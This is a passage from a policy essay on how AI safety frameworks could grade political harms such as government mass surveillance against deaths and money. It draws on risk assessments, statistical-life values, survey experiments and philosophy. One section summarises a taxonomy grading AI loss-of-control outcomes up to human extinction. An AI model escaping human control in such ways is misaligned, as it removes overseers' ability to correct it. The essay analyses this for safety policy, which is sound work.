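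The Dutch guidelines also treat intruders differently from the state. Under the digital security criterion, assessors score unwanted access to an organisation's computers "regardless of what is done with the access", and add a grade if the intruder has an ideological or geopolitical aim. This is close to the republican view that a power to interfere is harmful even when nobody uses it. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the country's telephone companies, the access alone would count. If the Dutch government gave itself the same access by law, it would presumably not be unwanted, and assessors would have to show that it had damaged rights or institutions.

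Even with a well-written definition, the results depend on who applies it. DSB concedes that nobody knows the true risk and that "who the risk is being assessed by does matter". The Dutch national coordinator for security and counterterrorism commissioned the Dutch assessment, and both Dutch intelligence services are among the seven organisations at the core of ANV. The civilian service also helped write the 2012 handbook. In Switzerland, 68% of the 265 experts worked in the public sector and only 6% in academia. For most scenarios with a hostile actor, the intelligence service alone rates the evidence that somebody intends to carry them out. For civil unrest, the federal police rate the intent and ability of the population.

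None of this suggests that Dutch or Swiss officials have distorted their scores. Most of the scenarios are about floods, blackouts and disease, and the best-informed people on these subjects often work for the government. The intelligence ratings concern how plausible a threat is, not how severe. The arrangement would fail in the message-reading case because the officials who knew the programme best would be running it. They could sincerely believe that it had improved public order, and anyone who disagreed would have to say so while the government was reading everybody's messages.

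Outside assessors, such as V-Dem's experts, would be freer to give a high grade than a government grading itself. An AI developer could also apply the Dutch definitions to a government that wanted to use its model. The developer would not be grading its own conduct, though the government might be its customer.

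## Converting lost freedom into deaths or money

An outside assessor who gives a repressive government a bad grade still has to decide how that grade compares with an epidemic or a ruined economy. One option is to set an exchange rate between harms. For example, one death could count as equal to a certain number of person-years without political freedom. The Swiss prices for disorder and distrust come close, but they don't put a price on freedom itself. Several AI safety rules already contain an exchange rate between deaths and money, though their drafters probably didn't intend to set one.

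### Implied prices in safety rules

When a rule sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at either a number of casualties or a sum of money, dividing the money by the number of casualties gives an implied price per casualty.

| Rule or scale | Casualties | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier 2025 version | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
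| SB 53 as enacted | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| 2024 grading rubric | 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, on the lowest reading of its words | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| MIT scale, top level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest price is a thousand times the lowest. Each rule sets one threshold for the number of deaths that would justify special precautions and a separate one for the amount of damage that would. A person can accept both thresholds without thinking the two outcomes equally bad, so the gap need not be a mistake, as it would be if these were real prices.

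California's legislature doubled its implied price per person without debating the value of a life. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the threshold as 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. The final law lowered the number to 50 people and kept the $1 billion, raising the implied price to $20 million. A legislator could have voted for the change simply to cover smaller disasters. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the rubric in the table, calls its own figures a "somewhat arbitrary threshold".

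### The value of a statistical life

Economists do have a price for deaths, called the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains it with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The group could expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

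The value of a statistical life varies between agencies and countries. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated regularly) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The OECD's *Mortality risk valuation in policy assessment* estimates about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones. Income is perhaps the most important reason for the difference, because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk, however much they want to live.

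Leaving a harm unpriced also has a consequence, which is that a cost-benefit total omits it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (January 2026) reported that the EPA would stop putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone. The agency considered the estimates too uncertain, and according to Good Morning America it said it would still consider lives saved. But if a cost-benefit analysis prices a power plant's new filters and not the deaths they prevent, the total includes only the filters. Lost political freedom is left out in the same way when an analysis prices everything else.

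### How much a year of freedom would have to be worth

An analyst who has no rate for freedom can still work out how high it would have to be for the message-reading case to match the pathogen:

equivalent deaths = person-years of lost freedom × weight ÷ years of life lost per death

The weight is the fraction of a year of life counted as lost for each year a person lives without political freedom. The illustrative cut in the exit rate added 1.5 billion person-years under rulers who would otherwise have lost power. If each person the pathogen kills loses 40 years of life, its 10,000 deaths amount to 400,000 lost life-years. Dividing 400,000 by 1.5 billion gives a break-even weight of about 0.00027, or 2 hours 20 minutes of each year.

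| Weight | As time out of each year | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53 minutes | 3,750 |
| 0.00027 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | Nearly 9 hours | 37,500 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 days | 375,000 |

Political freedom is very likely worth at least 2 hours 20 minutes a year to somebody who wants it, but the 1.5 billion person-years cover every resident, including those who don't care about politics. If we count only the 4% who would normally take part in politics, the total falls to 60 million person-years and the break-even weight rises to 0.0067, or about two and a half days a year.

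The total also depends on how much longer surveillance keeps the government in power. If it only reduces exits through protest by a quarter, the extra rule amounts to 60 million person-years even with everyone counted. Combining both cautious assumptions leaves 2.4 million person-years, and a year without freedom would then have to be as bad as losing two months of life for the programme to match the pathogen. If surveillance doesn't prolong the government's rule at all, there are no extra person-years, and the programme can't match the pathogen however heavily lost freedom is weighted. People who disagree about how the two compare may therefore disagree more about how surveillance affects exit rates than about the value of freedom.

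### What people would accept in place of elections

Asking people is the most direct way to estimate the weight. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) describes an experiment with about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The societies differed at random in six ways, including whether they held free elections, whether they had public health insurance and how much the respondent would earn there. The researchers could compare how much free elections and extra income each raised a society's rating, and so calculate how much income would make up for losing free elections.

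To give up elections, people would on average have needed extra income equal to 168% of their country's average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. The corresponding figures for public health insurance were 65%, 54% and 200%. Elections were worth about four times as much as public insurance to Americans, but only 1.2 times as much to the French. An analyst who knew how many lives public insurance saves could use these ratios to convert elections into lives without putting a price on either, though the answer would depend heavily on the country.

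In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) repeated the experiment in eight countries and added personal safety to the list of differences.

| Country | Extra income needed to give up free elections (median, as a share of average income) |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% |
| United States | 119% |
| Mexico | 90% |
| South Africa | 80% |
| Philippines | 67% |
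| India (urban) | 46% |
| Singapore | 41% |
| China (urban) | 27% |

In most of the countries, respondents valued safety at roughly the average income. Safety here meant moving from a society where people are frequently afraid to walk alone at night to one where they rarely are. Respondents in Singapore and the United States valued this change more highly. Those in China, India and Singapore cared more about it than about elections.

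These answers imply a very high weight. Average American income in the study is $6,000 a month, so 119% of annual income is about $86,000. If a life is worth $14.2 million and each death means 40 lost years of life, a year of life is worth $355,000. A year without free elections is then equivalent to losing 0.24 of a year of life, and at that weight 1.5 billion person-years without them are equivalent to about 9 million deaths. Even with the Chinese median of 27%, and the same American income and value of life, the weight is 0.055 and the total is about 2 million deaths.

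Such large numbers are doubtful for several reasons. People choosing between imaginary societies give up nothing real, and they tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. The transport department's figure is based on small payments for small reductions in risk, while the price of elections is compensation for losing them entirely. Dividing the price of elections by the transport department's figure probably overstates the weight.

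The 2023 experiment's price of 219% is also an extrapolation far beyond its data, because respondents saw only personal incomes between 0.8 and 1.25 times the national average. The 2026 experiment offered incomes up to 2.8 times the average and found that extra money mattered less as people had more of it. The American price was also much lower in 2026, at around 100% when calculated from ratings as in 2023. It is unclear why, because the list of differences, the incomes on offer and the survey company had all changed. The 2026 paper's own figures for the United States range from about 100% to about 300%.

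Both experiments covered only free elections. The message-reading government still holds elections but takes away privacy, free speech and the ability to organise, and the societies compared in the experiments did not differ in those freedoms. Adserà and colleagues thought in 2023 that a broader definition of democracy, including civil rights, would probably have raised the price. That is plausible, but neither experiment provides a price for private messages.

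### What life-satisfaction surveys can detect

Another method compares how satisfied people say they are with their lives across political systems, which avoids hypothetical choices. Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, used surveys from more than 110 countries to compare generations that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. More exposure to democracy was associated with higher life satisfaction, higher income and better health. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being*, which covers 144 countries from 2005 to 2020, also finds that democracy raises life satisfaction.

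Other studies find little or no effect. *Impact of episodes of regime transformation on subjective well-being* followed countries as they became more or less democratic and found no clear effect on well-being in either direction. That study controlled for income per head, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* cites earlier work by Welsch in which the effect of civil rights stopped being statistically significant once income was included. If democracy makes people happier partly by making them richer, controlling for income removes that part of the effect. Controlling for income is therefore right for estimating the value of freedom alone, but wrong for estimating everything that people lose with it.

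Even a perfect study of this kind would struggle to detect an effect as small as the break-even weight. Suppose a year of life at average satisfaction is worth 5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A weight of 0.00027 then means a fall of 0.0013 points. Answers typically have a standard deviation of about two points, so the average of 10,000 answers has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, about thirty times that fall. A fall of 0.1 points would mean a weight of 0.02 and 750,000 equivalent deaths, and many studies could miss that too. A finding of no clear effect therefore rules out almost none of the weights that matter here.

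An average also doesn't show who loses most. *Does legal freedom satisfy?* describes a study by Windsteiger and colleagues of the Covid-19 restrictions, in which life satisfaction fell further among people who valued their freedom more. In the message-reading case, the organisers of a banned party might be miserable while most of the country noticed no change.

### Lost income and infant deaths

Democracy may also make countries richer, and analysts know how to count lost income. Loriente builds on a 2019 study in which the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared growth before and after countries became democracies. After allowing for permanent differences between countries and for the economic slump that often comes just before a dictatorship falls, they estimated that democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run.

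If people in the message-reading country would earn $10,000 a year under democracy (an illustrative figure), losing a fifth of that costs each person $2,000 a year. The OECD's figure of $1 million per life for low- and middle-income countries makes a year of life worth $25,000. The weight is therefore 0.08 ($2,000 divided by $25,000), and the total is 3 million equivalent deaths. But the message-reading programme costs the economy only $10 per resident each year, so a government that used it to suppress its opponents could avoid nearly all of the $2,000 loss.

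Some of democracy's effects can be counted directly in deaths, without converting lost freedom into them. Big Think describes a *Lancet* study of 170 countries between 1970 and 2015, which concluded that democracies were better than autocracies at reducing mortality. The advantage was greatest for causes of death that foreign aid had mostly neglected and that require a working health service to address.

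Countries differ in many ways besides their politics, so comparisons within a country or a family are more convincing. The economist Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mothers before and after democratisation in 28 African countries. Infant mortality was 1.2 percentage points lower afterwards, a fall of about 12%. Brazil, which Big Think also discusses, introduced electronic voting in stages. People who read poorly had struggled to complete paper ballots, and many of their votes had not counted. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that after the change, governments spent more on health care and fewer babies had a low birth weight.

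In a country with a million births a year, a 1.2 percentage point difference in infant mortality is 12,000 deaths a year, more than the pathogen kills. But the African estimate comes from places where about one baby in ten died. Where infant mortality is 0.4%, a proportional change of 12% would be 480 deaths a year. These deaths belong with the other deaths in a severity assessment, and an analyst who also used them to value freedom would count them twice. They also reflect how well a government looks after its citizens, which a dictatorship with heavy surveillance and good clinics might do well.

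### When repression lowers the price

Every method that relies on what people want or how they feel can understate the losses of people who have adjusted to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to be content with very little. If citizens stop wanting elections after decades without them, a survey will show almost no loss.

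The 2026 experiment is consistent with this, since respondents in China put the lowest price on elections. At that price, taking away elections counts as only a sixth as much harm as it does in Argentina. Adserà and colleagues also found that the respondent's country accounted for over half of the explained variation in the value of elections, compared with about 30% for income and safety.

But adaptation can't explain the whole pattern, because India holds competitive national elections and respondents there put nearly as low a price on them as Singaporeans did. Some people may have concluded from experience that elections do little for them, and others may have been afraid to say what they thought in a survey. It would also be patronising to assume that anyone who cares more about safety than voting must have been conditioned to.

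An analyst can deal with part of this problem by using the same weight for everyone, whatever they currently prefer. The EPA does something similar when it recommends a single value of a statistical life for everyone in the affected population, regardless of age or income. With a single weight, a government can't lower the estimated harm of repression by getting people used to it. However, choosing that weight is as much a moral or political decision as a measurement.

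### Freedom apart from its effects

Estimates based on income, health and satisfaction treat freedom as a means to something else. If a dictatorship gave its people the same incomes, clinics and contentment as a democracy, these methods would value the difference between the two countries at zero. On Pettit's republican view, the people in the dictatorship would still be less free.

The experiments with imaginary societies do better here, because respondents saw income and health insurance separately from elections and still put a high price on elections. Respondents could have assumed that a society with elections would be better in other ways too, but Adserà and colleagues argued in 2023 that this made little difference. The price is still a sum of what elections are worth to each person, so it leaves out both any value self-government has beyond that sum and the preferences of people who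 will be born under the regime.

Adding up small losses is open to a further objection. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Nobody can free the technician without interrupting a football match watched by millions. Scanlon argued that the station should interrupt the match however large the audience, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to the technician's pain. On the same reasoning, if a year without political freedom is no worse for each person than losing 2 hours 20 minutes, then perhaps no number of such losses outweighs 10,000 deaths. The objection weakens if the loss to each person is much graver, as it surely is for someone who has had to give up a political party or a newspaper.

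### Raz and Chang on goods without a common measure

There may be no correct weight to give lost freedom against deaths or money. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Raz's test is to improve one option slightly. If it is still not better than the other, the two were not equal, because any improvement to one of two equal options would make it better.

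The pathogen and the message-reading programme do not seem equally bad. Suppose someone thinks hard about both and cannot say which is worse. If they were exactly equal, raising the pathogen's death toll from 10,000 to 10,001 would make it worse than the programme. But hardly anyone would call the pathogen worse because of one more death, and many would still be unsure at 11,000.

Raz also thought that refusing to exchange some goods for money is part of valuing them properly. A person who would drop a friend for the right sum doesn't understand friendship. Some people feel this way about the vote, and an experiment to find their price may record an extremely high number even though they wouldn't sell for any amount.

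Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, argues that such options can still be comparable, and proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo were both great artists, and it would be odd to call either one better or the two exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly a better artist than a hopeless sculptor. In a series of sculptors running from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, it seems unlikely that one small step could suddenly make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

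Chang's view suits this problem better than complete incomparability does, because people can rank extreme cases. Most would say that fifty years of lost political freedom for 50 million people is worse than one death and less bad than the deaths of half the population. Someone might be confident that the programme is worse than 1,000 deaths and less bad than a million, but unable to rank it against any number in between. With 1.5 billion person-years, those limits correspond to weights between 0.000027 and 0.027. This thousandfold range is too wide to settle on a single weight, but it excludes some answers, including the zero that a casualty count gives.

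A sceptic could reply that a precise rate exists and the range only reflects ignorance of it. For someone grading a harm today, the practical result is much the same.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

In a less ambitious method, assessors read descriptions of outcomes in pairs and pick the worse one in each pair, without assigning a price or a weight. With enough answers, a researcher can rank all the outcomes and see which ones people find hard to tell apart.

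For the Global Burden of Disease study of 2010, about 30,000 people compared pairs of imaginary patients and said which was healthier, which allowed researchers to rank 220 conditions by severity. These comparisons could not show how any condition compared with death, so the researchers also had to ask whether preventing illness in many people was better than saving fewer lives. Similarly, people would have to compare repression directly with epidemics, because ranking forms of repression only against each other would not show how they compare with deaths.

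Suppose a panel compares fifty years of the message-reading programme with epidemics of different sizes (the answers are illustrative).

| Deaths in the epidemic | Assessors who think the programme is worse |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 5% |

The majority view changes somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. On a scale where each level is ten times as severe as the last, that is enough to put the programme at the same level as epidemics that kill tens of thousands. It could also help fix the MIT scale, since Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in is far worse than the million deaths listed beside it.

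Assessors should also be able to answer that neither outcome is worse. If many of them give this answer for every epidemic from 5,000 to 500,000 deaths, the researcher can report that range instead of making them pick a single equivalent death toll. The researcher can then apply Raz's test by asking again with a few more deaths in each epidemic. If the answers don't change, the assessors probably didn't mean that the two outcomes were equally bad.

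A match of this kind allows much less arithmetic than a price does. It doesn't follow that the same programme in a country half the size equals half as many deaths, or that two such programmes equal twice as many. A government also couldn't subtract the lives its surveillance had saved from the matched deaths. An analyst could divide the matched deaths by the person-years to get a weight, but it would have the same defect as California's $20 million, because nobody on the panel would have agreed to apply it anywhere else.

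The results also depend on who is on the panel and how well they handle large numbers. In an experiment from the early 1990s, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Assessors who respond to epidemic deaths this way would give nearly the same answer in every row of the table. A researcher can check for this by giving different groups different death tolls and different numbers of people under surveillance. If the answers barely change when the programme covers 5 million people instead of 50 million, the panel is probably reacting to the idea of surveillance rather than its extent.

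## Setting severity levels that a safety framework could use

A developer cannot convene a panel for every new harm someone thinks of, so a safety framework needs severity levels described in advance. The table below is an invented example for political harm. No developer, regulator or researcher uses it, and its boundaries are arbitrary.

| Level | Share of population affected | Depth of restriction | Expected duration | Prospect of recovery |
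|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Annoyance, but people can do everything they did before | Under a month | Life returns to normal by itself |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | People give up some activities but have good substitutes | A month to a year | Courts or insurers can put things right |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | People lose something important, such as a job or the ability to protest safely | 1 to 5 years | Recovery takes a new law, a new government or a national effort |
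| 4 | 10% to 50% | People cannot organise against those in power | 5 to 25 years | Recovery takes a mutiny, an uprising or foreign pressure |
| 5 | Over 50% | People lose all political freedom, or their lives | Over 25 years | Nobody knows any way to restore what people lost |

An assessor grades each measure separately, and a value on a boundary takes the higher level. The message-reading case scores 5 for share because officials read everyone's messages, and 4 for depth because the opposition can no longer organise. An autocracy with an annual exit rate of 5% lasts 20 years on average, which is level 4 for duration. Recovery is also level 4 because elections continue but nobody can organise a campaign to win them.

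The pathogen kills 10,000 people, or 0.02% of a country of 50 million. Each loses about 40 years of life, and the deaths are irreversible. The cyberattack is assumed to disrupt work for most residents and require three years of national rebuilding. The fourth case is an ordinary large data breach, in which hackers copy the names, addresses and birth dates of a retailer's 10 million customers. The breach doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, but nobody can recall the data, and birth dates never change.

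| Case | Share | Depth | Duration | Recovery | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-reading case | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 320 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Pathogen | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Cyberattack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 135 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Data breach | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80 | 3.5 | 1 |

### How the arithmetic changes the order

The cyberattack ranks above the pathogen if the assessor multiplies the scores, and below it if the assessor averages them. If the lowest score caps the result, the pathogen falls to the same level as the data breach.

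The message-reading case ranks first each time, but this is weak evidence that it is worse than an epidemic, because the table favours harms that affect a large share of the population and doesn't count the dead. An assessor who counted only the 500,000 people whom surveillance deters would lower the case's rating for share of the population to level 3. Its average would then be 3.75, below the pathogen's.

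Averaging lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. The data breach therefore ties with an attack that destroys $100 billion of property, only because the theft of birth dates can't be undone.

Multiplying the scores penalises low ones more heavily, which helps with the breach, but the levels are labels rather than quantities. The country's 50 million residents outnumber the people the pathogen kills by 5,000 to one, yet the scores for share differ only by a factor of five. Duration and recovery also overlap, because an irreversible loss usually lasts a long time. Multiplying them therefore partly double-counts the same fact.

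A cap would badly underrate the persecution of a minority. If a government banned a religious group of 250,000 people, 0.5% of the population, from meeting, publishing or voting for 30 years, the cap would put the case at level 2 no matter how complete the loss was.

Minimum conditions work better than any of these sums. For example, a political harm might count as severe if it affects at least 10,000 people and reaches level 4 for depth and level 3 on at least two of the other measures. The message-reading case and the banned religious group would qualify. The data breach would not, and neither would a message-reading programme that a court shut down after six months. A framework could add this rule to its existing thresholds for deaths and money, and count a harm as severe if it meets any one of them.

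### Testing the rules for reporting incidents

A severity level has no effect until a rule requires somebody to act when a harm reaches it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well such rules detect the incidents they are meant for. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

1. whether AI helped cause the incident
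2. whether existing law excludes it, for example because it is military
3. whether it belongs on a short list that always needs a response, such as help with a biological weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a developer's loss of control
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge the whole group together
5. whether it has caused harm at level 4 or 5, using MIT's harm categories
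6. whether containing it requires countries to cooperate
7. whether it does permanent damage in one country that affects others
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere

Incidents on the short list escalate at once, and so do severe harms that spread across borders. Weaker signs of a wider risk lead to an alert, and assessors discard everything else.

Gomez and colleagues applied these criteria to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used an Anthropic coding tool. Two led to alerts, and assessors would have discarded the other three. One of those three was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which fell under a military exclusion.

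The severity scale has no way to combine categories, and this affected two of the escalated incidents. Both scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. In one, people used the chatbot Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

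Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both incidents passed the severity test once assessors judged the many small harms as a group. This is hard to reconcile with scores that stop at level 3, and it suggests that the result depended partly on the assessors' sense of how bad the harm was. Ten incidents are also a small sample, and other assessors might have judged them differently.

The message-reading case would probably not escalate. Officials could call the programme a matter of national security, and assessors might then have to discard the case. If they did assess it, it could reach level 4 for human rights and still get no more than an alert, because the harm stays within one country.

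### Alarms for harms that never start or end

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 all rest on the assumption that an incident is an event. They therefore fit standing conditions badly, meaning continuing harms that no single event starts or ends. If such a harm counts as a permanent emergency, people ignore the constant alerts, but if it doesn't count as an emergency, nobody has to respond.

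One remedy is to group related incidents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause. It also sets several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Incidents involving the same surveillance software could be added up in a similar way. If 40 police forces each used the same product to read the messages of 20,000 people, each force would affect 0.04% of the country, which is level 1 in the illustrative table. Together they would affect 800,000 people, or 1.6%, which is level 3.

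Another remedy is to act before anyone can confirm the harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die. By contrast, SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

Gomez and colleagues would allow early triggers under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the warning sign and the harm. A government's order for software that reads every private message could meet all three. Once the software works, the opposition may be too weak to get it removed. The seller knows about the order but may never learn what happened to the opposition.

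For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set limit. An AI developer could likewise respond when a harm becomes unusually frequent or severe, or begins to affect different people. This requires agreed definitions and continuous data, but each company publishes only occasional figures, using its own definitions.

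An alarm based on abnormal change can miss political harm, because the baseline can shift. A monitor that compared each year with the previous one would raise the alarm when participation first fell, but not again for decades, even if participation stayed low. The monitor would need a record from before the programme began, kept by somebody outside the government.

### Grading by severity and persistence

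The outcomes of losing control over AI are similarly hard to grade, because they range from a nuisance to human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research grade them by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt).

One taxonomy has three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very expensive, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. The line between the first two is $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the $1 billion threshold that the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

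Persistence is useful for assessing surveillance harms, but it differs from the prospect of recovery. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. The harm from the message-reading system might be easy to interrupt, because a court could switch the system off in a day, but political parties could take 20 years to re-form. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues cover more of the recovery because they divide reversibility into four stages: containing the harm, regaining control, repairing the technology and restoring society. The message-reading case could pass the first three stages within a week and remain at the fourth for a generation.

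In practice, Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence in their taxonomy. They enter the same estimate for each, so both axes of their graph show the same number. They acknowledge that this proxy may not be perfect and suggest that later work could use health or wellbeing. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 publications and kept the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate. This method would tend to exclude a scenario in which people lost their freedom but the economy kept running.

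The taxonomy does not cover a government that deliberately runs its own surveillance system, because nobody has lost control of the AI. Its dollar threshold would also have the same weakness as California's, because the message-reading programme would cross it after almost three years even if the opposition's position had not changed.

### A capability threshold for reading messages

If a developer treated the message-reading case as it treats biological weapons, it could get from a severity level to a capability threshold in five steps.

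1. The developer decides that the outcome is severe enough, for example by using the minimum conditions above.
2. It writes down how a government would get there: collect the messages, read them, identify the organisers and send officials to obstruct them.
3. It looks for the step that used to stop governments. If each resident sends 20 messages a day (an illustrative figure), somebody has to read a billion. At ten seconds a message, this would take about 350,000 people working eight hours a day.
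4. It sets the capability threshold at the ability that removes this obstacle, such as finding most of the planned protests in a very large collection of messages at a price a government could pay.
5. It builds a test of that ability and decides which safeguards a model needs once it passes.

The test would not be difficult to build. A developer could generate messages between 10,000 invented people, use slang and hints in some of the messages to refer to 50 planned protests, and measure how many of the protests the model found, how many people it wrongly linked to them and how much the search cost.

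Nobody would have to prove that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI measures proxies for dangerous abilities and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

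Setting a useful threshold is harder. Reading a billion messages for signs of protest takes much the same skill as searching a company's emails for fraud. Leading models can already do such work, so a threshold set at this ability would probably apply to all of them. Removing the ability would make the models much less useful, so the safeguards would have to govern who may process other people's messages in bulk and for what purpose.

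### How much of the harm to attribute to the model

A government that uses an AI model to read everyone's messages also needs telephone companies, police and a willingness to use them, so a developer has to estimate how much of the harm its model adds. The legal test that OpenAI follows in California is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, with no percentage specified. OpenAI's biological threshold is more specific because it uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline.

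The same comparison works for entrenchment. Assume that the regime's exit rate is 5% a year without digital surveillance, 4% with the keyword filters and other tools of 2021, and 2% with a frontier model that analyzes the meaning of every message. The regime would last 20, 25 or 50 years on average, respectively. Surveillance adds 30 years in total, and the frontier model accounts for 25 of them, or 1.25 billion of the 1.5 billion extra person-years.

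The answer changes if the developer compares its model with a rival's. If the government could buy a slightly worse model that lowered the exit rate to 2.2%, the regime would still last about 45.5 years, and the developer could say that its own model added only 4.5. Each of five developers could truthfully make the same argument, and together they would accept responsibility for very little of the 25 years. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this because it leaves competitors' newer models out of the comparison.

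However, a fixed baseline can overstate the effect of one developer refusing the contract, because the refusal may prevent almost no harm if the government buys from a rival. The baseline is therefore suitable for deciding whether a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but the comparison with rivals better predicts what one company's refusal would achieve.

### The case for leaving surveillance out

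OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can test for abilities that closely correspond to the potential for harm, and surveillance may not meet this "measurable" criterion. A model that finds 45 of 50 hidden protests might help a dictatorship silence its opponents or help a democracy's police carry out a lawful warrant. Which of these happens depends on the courts, the police and the rulers, and testing the model would not measure those.

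Supporters of inclusion can reply that biological tests have the same limitation, since testing a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't show whether anybody wants to release one. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A lack of expertise stops many would-be attackers, so a test of expertise shows a good deal about the danger. But in many countries, law or public resistance prevents mass surveillance, and a better model doesn't remove either.

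Critics can also argue that laws and usage policies suit surveillance better than capability thresholds do, because they apply to what a customer does and can permit a search for fraud while forbidding a search for protesters. OpenAI already takes a similar view of harmful manipulation. But a law offers little protection when the government that writes it also conducts the surveillance, and a usage policy works only if the developer can see how customers use its model.

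One political objection is that private companies would be grading governments, some of which are their customers. Nobody elected these companies, and a firm that earns a lot from a government has a reason to grade it leniently. It might also grade foreign governments more harshly than its own. One reply is that companies already make such judgements when they decide whom to sell to, and written levels would at least let outsiders check them. But publishing the levels would not remove the conflict of interest, which is one reason to prefer a rule that needs no grading.

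### Flat prohibitions

A flat prohibition bans a use regardless of how much harm it does in a particular case. The best-known examples are in the EU AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025. The banned practices include building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras, inferring people's emotions at work or school in most circumstances, and predicting purely from someone's personality or profile that they will commit a crime. A regulator who finds a company building such a facial-recognition database doesn't need to show that it deterred anyone from protesting.

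Prohibitions also suit people who refuse to trade rights against other gains, because a government can't defend a banned practice by pointing to the lives it saves. They are quicker to apply than a severity scale, and they leave assessors less room to be lenient.

But some of the EU's bans have conditions or exceptions. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so somebody still has to judge severity. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent terrorist attack, if national law allows it. None of the bans mentions reading private messages, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, so the message-reading programme could well be legal under it.

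A severity scale and a list of prohibitions can work together. A legislature could use the scale to decide which practices are bad enough to ban, and officials would then enforce the bans without grading each case.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic's flat prohibition on two uses of its Claude models led to a conflict with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts with the department did not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

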